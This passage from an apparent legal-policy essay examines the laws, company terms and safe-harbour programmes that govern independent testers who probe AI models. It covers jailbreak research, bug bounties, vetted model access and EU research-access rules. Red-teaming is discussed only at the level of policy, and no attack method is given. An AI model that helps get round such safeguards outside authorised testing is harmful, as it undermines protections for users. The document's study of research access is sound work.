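The First Amendment is unlikely to protect testers. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a journalist said he had traded child abuse images online to research a story. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction and refused to recognise a defence for reporters. His images showed real children, so his defence was weaker than an AI tester's would be. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a case about possessing obscene films at home, to dismiss a charge of privately possessing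 obscene AI-generated images. The government appealed. But the judge let the charge of producing the images stand, and a tester who prompts an image generator is also producing images.

She would probably also be detected. American providers must report apparent child abuse images to a national clearinghouse, which passes reports to the police, and she would then have to explain her research plan to them.

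Testers therefore look for indirect evidence. They can check whether an image generator refuses the request, without letting it complete the picture, or test separately whether it will draw children and whether it will draw nudity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the methods that most companies use "indirect and imperfect". A model might pass every indirect test and still produce the images for someone who words the request differently.

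Whether a tester can lawfully generate a sexual deepfake of an adult depends on which act the law forbids. The main US federal law on these images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, punishes people who publish them or threaten to. A tester who generates one and deletes it does not break that law, though a state law may be stricter. English law also punishes creating such an image without the person's consent.

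### Britain's authorised testers

English law on child abuse images is about as strict. Generating a realistic image counts as "making" it, which carries up to ten years in prison. Proving a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one. In *Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer said he had collected such images for academic research. The High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but told courts to be sceptical of the claim.

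The government decided that this blocked useful safety work. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, which explains amendments to a crime bill, the minister Lord Hanson (2025) said that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets a government minister create, by regulations, a defence for people the minister has authorised to test technology. They may investigate whether someone built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, or test whether it can be used that way. The offences the defence can cover include those involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and sexual deepfakes of adults.

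Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it gives nobody a defence by itself. A minister must first make regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The minister can then set conditions for each tester, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In its papers, the UK Government defends that power by citing the sensitivity of the material and the risk of an authorised tester seriously breaching the safety rules. A British researcher who starts before the regulations exist, or without an authorisation, has no more protection than she had in 2025.

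An independent academic may not get authorisation even then. The Act allows the minister to authorise any "person", but AISI expects "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, as an example. It makes sense to keep the group small, because every tester will create illegal images and must store or destroy them safely. But officials will choose who may check the AI developers, and they may choose some of the developers themselves. An academic's best chance is probably to work with an authorised charity.

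The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program, file or service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government had not brought this offence into force by late August 2026. Once it does, a researcher will commit the offence just by downloading a model retrained for this purpose, even if she never uses it. She would have a defence if she could prove that she did it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It is uncertain whether an academic study counts as preventing crime, and an authorisation under section 111 would be much safer, since the new defence can cover this offence too.

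### Defences for security research in Portugal and Britain

Some countries have gone further than the US charging policy and put protection for security researchers into law. Unlike the policy, a statutory defence binds the courts and survives a change of prosecutor. Portugal added an article to its cybercrime law headed "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. It took effect on 3 April 2026 and protects people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and report them, provided they do only what is needed to find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that they must also delete any data they obtained within 10 days of the flaw being fixed.

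Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and has no statutory defence for security research. One researcher told The Record that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and then raised concerns with a senior police officer, who told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. In May 2026, the government announced it would reform the Act through its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign said in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* that the test would be whether the bill delivers a "clear, workable statutory defence" that includes research into vulnerabilities.

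These defences would cover some AI testing. A prompt that makes a company's assistant leak customers' data exposes a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and a tester in Lisbon who reports it promptly has a good claim to protection. A jailbreak that produces attack code is less clearly covered, because it gets past a safeguard without exposing anyone's data. Tests for political bias, bad medical advice or racial discrimination would almost certainly not be covered, since Portugal's defence depends on cybersecurity and Britain's plans have the same focus.

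That gap matters less for a tester who uses her own account in the ordinary way, because she is not entering a computer without permission and so does not need a defence to hacking. It matters more if she has to create accounts after a ban or get behind a login to find out how a system treats people. In Portugal, the law may excuse her if she finds a data leak that way, but it will not if she finds that a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

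## When the provider sets the terms

A tester who breaks no law can still lose her access if a company decides she broke its terms. Suppose Anthropic closes the account of a researcher in Chicago after she sends Fable 5 several hundred jailbreak prompts for a study of its safeguards. If she sues to have the account restored, the First Amendment almost certainly won't help her, because a private company made the decision.

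### Private companies and state action

The producers in *Halleck*, a case about New York's public-access television channels, had a stronger argument for state action than the researcher does. State rules required cable companies to set aside the channels and offer airtime first come, first served, and the city chose the non-profit that ran them. The Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body can become one in a few situations, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, when the government compels its decision, or when the two act jointly. The dissenters thought the non-profit had taken over the city's duty to run an open forum.

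Selling access to a chatbot has never been a government function, and nobody compelled Anthropic to close this account. Joint action with the government may matter more in future, because Anthropic reviews applications for the least restricted level of access to its Mythos models "in collaboration with the US government", according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. If a federal official vetoed a university team's application because of something the team had published, the team could argue that the refusal was state action, but the argument would probably fail if officials only gave advice and Anthropic made the decision.

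The company may also have its own First Amendment arguments. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court made no final ruling on the Florida and Texas laws before it, but the majority treated social-media moderation as protected editing and said that a state may not interfere with it just to get a better balance of views. If Congress required AI companies to readmit suspended testers, a company could cite *Moody* to argue that the law overrode its editorial choices.

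I doubt that a First Amendment defense would work for an ordinary account closure, which affects who may use the model, not what it outputs. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, because hosting recruiters did not make the schools speak. The company would have a better case against a law specifying which questions its model must answer.

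### What breaking the terms can cost

Account suspension is the most likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the leading companies' terms let them close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The researcher could sue for breach of contract, but she would have to show that the company broke a promise, which is difficult when the terms reserve the right to suspend her. Anthropic's terms also disclaim any warranty that its products will be available, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

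The company could also sue a researcher for breach of contract if she broke its terms. It would normally have to prove a financial loss, and a few hundred prompts from a paying customer don't cause much. But the threat may still stop someone without a lawyer. In 2023, Midjourney warned in its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money from You" if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money. Downloaded models can also come with terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation, so a researcher who helped an author sue could lose permission to use the model even though she still had the file.

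A researcher whose account is suspended may lose more than the study that led to the suspension. Many researchers use one account for all their work with a model, and Longpre and colleagues reported that fear of losing it put people off safety testing. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) advises research programmes with several members to set up a single account, and says that the company acts when an organisation's prompts reach its threshold for violations. One member's jailbreak tests could therefore cut off a colleague who is studying something else.

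### The 2024 proposal for safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their rules, and the group found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

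Several companies had already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but the promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper.

The group also described how uncertainty changed the research. Some people chose milder tests, such as using text instead of images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programme. This evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it left out anyone too worried to start such research. The authors withheld most details of the suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous.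 The study shows that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, the company would agree not to sue the researcher, treat her research as authorised under hacking law, waive any terms that forbade it and, if someone else sued her, say publicly that she had acted in good faith. In return, she would test only the systems the policy covered, respect other users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of her good faith. If the two disagreed, she would have to justify her conduct in court.

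The technical safe harbour is harder to design because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. The group suggested that universities and non-profits could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could compare its prompts with the registered plan before suspending it, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals within, say, 30 days.

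Registration would help university laboratories most, because one suggested test was whether the account belonged to a recognised institution. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned over his tests with film characters, might have failed that test. The authors conceded that they needed to address counterarguments to their proposals more fully.

### HackerOne's standard promise

The industry has since turned much of the legal half of that proposal into standard wording. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which organisations that run a reporting programme on its platform can choose to adopt. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy for security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

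HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers anyone who tests the adopting company's own AI system in good faith and reports the results to the company while its programme is active. Testers need not hold a university post or apply in advance, but someone who only publishes a paper may not qualify. The company promises not to sue or report these testers, including for getting past its technical protections, and exempts their research "on a limited basis" from terms that would interfere with it. That exemption should make it harder to justify suspending a tester for the same research, but the company does not promise to restore a closed account or hear an appeal.

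HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and to look to common practice if the researcher disagrees. It also says they must not withdraw the protection afterwards. These rules improve on the policies of 2024, but they appear in HackerOne's guidance, not in the statement that companies adopt. The guidance also doesn't name anyone to settle disputes.

The statement covers safety as well as security, since it applies to tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". It does not mention bias, though a model that gives women worse medical advice probably has such a flaw. But the researcher must also use the findings mainly to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants harms those applicants, but its users are employers, so a company that disliked a study of the tool could argue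 that the study fell outside the promise.

### Anthropic's reporting programmes

Anthropic uses HackerOne's platform but wrote its own safe harbour for the bug-bounty policy it posted there on 7 May 2026. The wording matches that of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in which the company promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities. Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had criticised the company for reserving that discretion.

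Both policies cover flaws in Anthropic's websites, apps and other systems, but exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and harmful answers, but makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts. Researchers who report a covered vulnerability must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about it, and neither policy sets a deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

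Anthropic promised to review cyber jailbreaks sent to the reporting programme it opened after the export order, but its announcement did not say whether testers would be protected from suspension or who would judge their good faith. The programme does not cover bias or most other safety problems. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and that it publishes those prompts itself. This removes much of the legal worry about extracting them, at least for Claude.

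The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies may also discourage publication. A jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This is a sensible measure of danger, since attackers can use a published method. But a researcher can raise her own finding's rating by publishing it, and after June she might reasonably worry about how officials would react to a high rating.

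Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), approved applicants get a free version of the latest model to attack and can earn up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a wide range of questions about biological threats. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Because Anthropic authorises the attacks, this is probably the safest way for a researcher to test its biological safeguards, but it may not suit one who needs to publish.

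For other safety research, Anthropic offers free credits, typically worth $1,000. The credits do not exempt anyone from its usage policy, so a jailbreak researcher can still lose her account. An Anthropic employee already working closely with her can request an exemption. This favors well-connected researchers, which was one of the complaints in 2024.

Many bias studies use ordinary questions, so the lack of protection matters less for them. A researcher who asks Fable 5 for medical advice, writing as different patients, probably breaks no rule. If she tries to make the model produce racial abuse, she probably breaks one, and none of Anthropic's programmes clearly protects her.

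### Vetted access to Mythos

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Security professionals apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026 to three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and people who look for bugs in return for rewards. They need a paid account and government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
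- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and writing attack code. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users per organisation. This is the level that Anthropic reviews with the government.

Successful applicants get a model that blocks less of their security work, but the programme is not a safe harbour. The usage policy still applies in full, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

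Defense Access also serves people who want to use Mythos to study other software more than people who want to study Mythos itself. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in a web browser fits the programme well. A psychologist's study of whether Mythos flatters its users doesn't fit any of the listed activities. She could test Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, but she would not learn how Mythos behaves without those safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about its earlier programme for sharing Mythos with selected partners, said the company planned to give priority to "safety testers", among others.

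At first, partners in that programme had to keep their findings inside it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let them share findings with regulators, open-source developers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. This substantial concession also shows that the original restriction had depended entirely on the company.

### Why companies want control

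Anthropic restricts access mainly to prevent misuse. Breaking into a network for a client involves the same steps as breaking in to steal. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority, neither of which can be determined from a prompt. Checking a tester's identity before unlocking such abilities therefore seems reasonable, even though it excludes some honest people.

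Companies also worry about copying. A large benchmark and a distillation attempt can both involve thousands of automated questions, so the company may not be able to tell them apart. HackerOne's statement lists duplicating a system to build a competitor as an example of conduct that may fall outside good faith. An academic who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how bias spreads should ask for permission first.

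Companies also have reason to set rules because a successful test may expose other customers' data. But monitoring for misuse reduces testers' own privacy. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, including researchers' unpublished questions. It is developing a system that would let businesses store this data themselves while automated checks continue.

Longpre and colleagues did not deny that misuse was a danger, but they objected that a company that chooses its own examiners can choose friendly ones, and that examiners who hope to be chosen again have a reason to be lenient. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network and decides which of them to use for each project. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as having similar power over security firms, which now compete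 partly on whether they can get the best models.

Some of the independent testers a company selects will do honest work under these conditions, and they can still find serious flaws. But outsiders can't tell whether the company turned away the people most likely to embarrass it, especially when it doesn't explain its refusals. Anthropic says it gets too many applications for free credits to explain each rejection. The risk of misuse justifies checks on who can make a model write attack code. It is a much weaker reason for controlling what researchers publish about flaws the company has already fixed, or for denying suspended researchers an independent appeal.

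### What a company's promise cannot do

Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a hospital builds a patient chatbot on Claude, and a tester makes it reveal another patient's records. Anthropic's promise does not cover systems that other organisations own, so the hospital could still sue her. HackerOne's statement also binds only the company that adopts it. If someone else takes legal action against her, that company promises to make known that she acted in good faith, which may help her defence but doesn't end the case.

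A company's permission doesn't bind prosecutors. It still helps against a hacking charge, because the main federal offence depends on whether access was authorised, but it is no defence to creating illegal images of children. Anthropic promises to keep the names of people who report vulnerabilities confidential, except when it faces court orders or other legal demands.

Anthropic's promise not to sue is also subject to its legal obligations, and no company can waive a government order. Even if Anthropic had promised in writing never to suspend the account of the Canadian postdoc in Boston, it would still have had to do so on 12 June, because no court would have ordered it to break the law.

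## Laws that give researchers access or limit restrictions

A legislature can limit the orders its own officials issue, which companies have no power to waive, and it can force companies to open their records. Some American state legislators have tried to limit officials through right-to-compute laws, which limit a state's power to restrict private use of computing and AI. The European Union has required companies to open their records, although its rules give researchers access to data more readily than use of a model.

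### Montana's right to compute

Montana enacted the first such law in April 2025. Section 3 of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the government restrict people's ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

This is strict scrutiny in nearly the words that courts use. Under the First Amendment, courts usually apply that test only if a researcher shows that a restriction targets the content of speech, which can be hard for computing. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article, gives the example of a driverless car, where writing the software can be expressive but running it to steer the car is purely functional. Montana's definition of computational resources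 covers hardware, software, algorithms, services and machine learning without making that distinction. Downloaded model weights clearly fit, and a chatbot on a provider's server probably counts as a service.

Section 3 describes the restrictions as ones that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", which can be read in two ways. A researcher would say the phrase explains why every restriction on computing needs a strong justification. Section 2 supports her reading, because it contains the legislature's finding that the two rights include a right to own and use technological tools. The state would say that she must first prove an infringement, which would again raise the question of whether running a model is expression. If she owns the computer, she could still rely on her right to property. The word "citizens" might also make it harder for a noncitizen, such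 as a Canadian working in Missoula, to rely on the section.

The definition of "government actions" may also exclude restrictions on testing a model's safeguards. It covers laws, policies, permits and tests that restrict the "common or intended use" of a resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. Asking a model about a rare disease is a common use, but a state lawyer could argue that breaking its safeguards is neither common nor intended, especially if the model's licence forbids it. The tester would answer that people have long tested software by trying to break it.

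The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk policy, dealing with fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could also cite national security, but it would have to prove that the restriction was necessary.

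The protection for "lawful purposes" could also be circular, because if Montana made it a crime to run a particular model, running it would no longer be lawful. A court would probably ask whether the use would be lawful without the challenged ban, since otherwise the act would not limit the harshest restrictions. Generating sexual images of children would stay illegal on either reading. Section 5 also does not affect copyright and trade-secret claims.

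The act sets no penalties, names no enforcement agency and doesn't expressly let anyone sue. The section headings in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2025* (2025) don't mention remedies either. A researcher would probably ask a state court to declare the restriction invalid, or raise the act as a defence if the state prosecuted her. A federal court could not order Montana's officials to obey the act, because the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal judges may not order state officials to follow state law.

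Officials still seem to take the act seriously. In *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, Vanderby (2026) reports that local officials complain the act is hampering the regulation of unpopular development. If the act makes counties hesitate to regulate data centres, for which it has an express exception, it would probably make them hesitate to ban an AI model too.

### Device bans, licences and federal orders

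If a public university in Montana banned a Chinese chatbot the way Texas banned TikTok, the act would probably still allow the ban on university-owned laptops, because it protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of" computing. A professor could claim to be the university's invitee, but legislators were probably not thinking of an employer's rules for its own equipment.

A rule that covered her personal laptop because she read work email on it would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Texas only had to act reasonably, but Montana would have to show that a milder rule, such as requiring a separate, secured app for email, could not protect its data.

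The university might still be able to defend its chatbot ban. Montana's constitution gives a Board of Regents control of the public universities, and in 2022 the state's supreme court held that the legislature could not make the board allow guns on campus. If the regents themselves adopted the ban, they could argue that the legislature can't control their computer policy either.

The act would help most against a licensing rule. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports these laws, warn in *Right to Compute Explained* that licences tied to computing power could stop independent researchers from training advanced models without approval. If a Montana agency required a permit to run large open-weight models, a researcher could make the agency justify the requirement, perhaps without having to prove that weights are speech.

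But the legislature could create the same licence itself, because one legislature can't bind the next with an ordinary statute, and a later, more specific law would normally prevail. The researcher would then have to argue that Montana's constitution had always protected computing. Section 2 says it has, but courts decide what the constitution means.

The act can't protect researchers from a federal order such as the one in June 2026. Under Section 6, the act has no effect on federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme in any case. Montana tested this in 2009 by declaring guns made and kept in the state exempt from federal firearms rules, and federal courts held that law invalid.

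### Bills in other states

Montana appears to be the only state with such a law. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (Local Solutions Support Center, April 2026) listed five similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most based on a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) named only Montana as having enacted one.

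New Hampshire adopted neither of its two proposals. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment in January, after a committee voted 17–0 against it. The other proposal, a bill that closely followed Montana's act, was sent to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina's bill was still in committee in March, and the state's two-year session ended in May. The Support Center did not include Virginia's bill among those it described as moving.

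Ohio's bill got further, as a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect "any person's" lawful use, development and possession of computing resources, so it avoids Montana's difficulty with the word "citizens". It would be less useful against a device ban because it counts rules on public employees' use of AI as a compelling interest, though a professor in Columbus could still argue that a ban was broader than necessary.

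### Getting data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data through two routes.

The main route gives "vetted researchers" access to data that outsiders can't see. They must belong to a research organisation such as a university or non-profit institute, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and can keep it secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. Researchers outside the EU can qualify, but their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Studies of discrimination or bad medical advice therefore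 fit well, although most protections for security research exclude them.

The national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, decides applications in the country where the service has its European base. A researcher elsewhere in the EU can apply through her own country's regulator, which gives an initial opinion. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, the deciding regulator has 80 working days to rule. If it approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request that specifies the data and how the researcher will access it.

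A researcher can ask for more than public posts. The 2025 rules give examples, including records of what users saw, data on how a service moderates content, and the results of tests on new features. The regulator can require her to work with sensitive data in a secure environment instead of receiving a copy.

A company has 15 days to ask the regulator for changes, and only on two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create significant weaknesses in the service's security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or something else that serves the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

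The second route covers data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it without a university post or a regulator's prior approval. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including by forbidding automated collection in its terms.

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International public data about the German election. The order was preliminary and X contested it, so it is weak precedent, but it shows that researchers don't always have to wait for the Commission. They have less control on the main route, because the regulator makes the request and they would have to challenge the regulator if it refused.

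### ChatGPT joins the list

*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. The Act already applied to some AI features within other designated services, such as the Grok chatbot on X.

The question was whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine. User numbers were not an obstacle, since OpenAI had declared 159.1 million a month, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users. The Commission similarly relied on ChatGPT's ability to respond to users' questions, including by searching the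 web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

OpenAI does not have to comply yet. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027. After that, OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches.

A pharmacologist in Ghent might want to know how often ChatGPT gives people wrong drug doses. She would apply for a sample of health conversations with the names removed, and for the results of any tests OpenAI ran before it changed how the model answers such questions. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would decide on her application. OpenAI would probably object that its test results are trade secrets, and might offer summary figures instead. The regulator would then have to decide whether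 those figures were good enough for her study.

She could never learn from her own prompts what millions of users had asked. But Article 40 can hardly be read as a right to use ChatGPT without its filters or to keep an account that OpenAI wants to close. A request for the model's weights would fall under the exception for security and trade secrets. The route for public data also offers her little, because most chatbot conversations are private.

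It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI's earlier figure of 120.4 million users was for its search feature alone, and the company might argue that the designation does not cover conversations without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision. The designation does not extend to Anthropic's models, so it does not help researchers who study Claude.

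### Research under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

Under these exclusions, for example, a laboratory in Paris that retrains an open-weight model purely to study how safeguards fail doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for commercial developers. But the exclusions don't oblige anyone to supply a model. Fable 5 was a commercial product, so the exclusions don't cover it, even when a scientist uses it.

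Article 92 gives the Commission, rather than researchers, the power to access commercial models. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, when documents alone have not settled whether its developer is following the rules. It may also investigate a powerful model for systemic risks, which in this Act means large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

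The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate AI models, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. Appointment is probably the strongest form of access European law gives academics, because a developer can't turn them away for being critical. But the Commission decides whom to appoint and what questions they answer. Panel members can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation, so it makes sense for an outsider with a worrying result to show it to one of them.

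### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to what independent testers have asked for. Companies can sign it to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

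Companies that sign the Code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model after its release, as well as to the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, where it exists. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. A psychologist who wanted to study Mythos without its safeguards could cite this commitment, but only if her subject counted as a systemic risk. The Code's main list covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. A study of flattery might just qualify as manipulation research, but a study of racial bias in hiring probably would not qualify.

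The Code's signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. This covers both the legal and technical parts of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse other people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. This improves on Anthropic's bug-bounty programme for biological safeguards, which has no such limit.

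The promise has two weaknesses. It protects evaluators a company has given access to under the Code, so it may not protect an uninvited tester with an ordinary account. The Code is also not a contract with researchers. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account after she published a critical paper, she could complain to the Commission, which might treat the closure as evidence that the company was not meeting its duties under the Act. She would find it much harder to get a court to order the account reopened.

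Like a company's own promises, the Code also could not have overridden the June order.

### Freedom of science

Many constitutions outside the United States explicitly protect science. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. It binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had violated the article by imposing new conditions on foreign universities, which had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. The article can therefore defeat a law that obstructs research, but it has not given researchers a way to make a private company supply a research tool.

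Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law is stronger in one respect, because it guarantees freedom of research and lists no grounds for restricting it. The state can therefore restrict research only to protect another constitutional value. If a German state banned DeepSeek from its universities' computers, a professor could require the state to weigh her research against the danger to data or security. Judge Pitman never weighed research against such dangers in the Texas TikTok case. As in Texas, her case would be strongest for using the model's weights on an isolated server.

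Germany's Constitutional Court has also read the article as imposing duties on the state. In a 1973 ruling on university governance, it held that the state must provide working institutions for free research, and that individual scholars can claim the measures they need to keep their freedom. A professor might use this ruling to argue for basic equipment, but a claim to a subscription to a particular company's model would be much harder to justify, and the duty falls on the state rather than the company.

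German judges consider constitutional rights when they interpret private contracts. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on removing posts and suspending accounts because they did not guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to respond. The case concerned freedom of expression on a very large social network, and a chatbot is not a forum in the same way. Still, a suspended tester has a better argument for a hearing in Germany than in the United States.

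Article 15 of the UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and commits governments to respect the freedom that research needs. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. Britain ratified it but has not made it enforceable in British courts. Individuals can complain to a UN committee about countries that have accepted its complaints procedure, including Germany, but the committee's findings don't bind courts in the way a judgment does.

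None of these three provisions has yet given a researcher an enforceable claim to use a private company's AI model. European law offers more access to information that governments hold. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression can include a right to that information for people who inform the public, and it mentioned academic researchers. A European researcher could cite this ruling when requesting information about her government's own tests of a model, although the government would probably object on security grounds.

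### Bills in Congress

A statutory safe harbour in the United States could bind prosecutors and other companies, which a company's promise cannot do. Congress has come closest with the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators of both parties introduced in 2021 and again in 2023. The bill would have required large social-media platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. It also proposed legal protection for researchers who collected public data responsibly. Neither version passed, and both were written for services that host users' posts, so they probably would not have covered chatbots.

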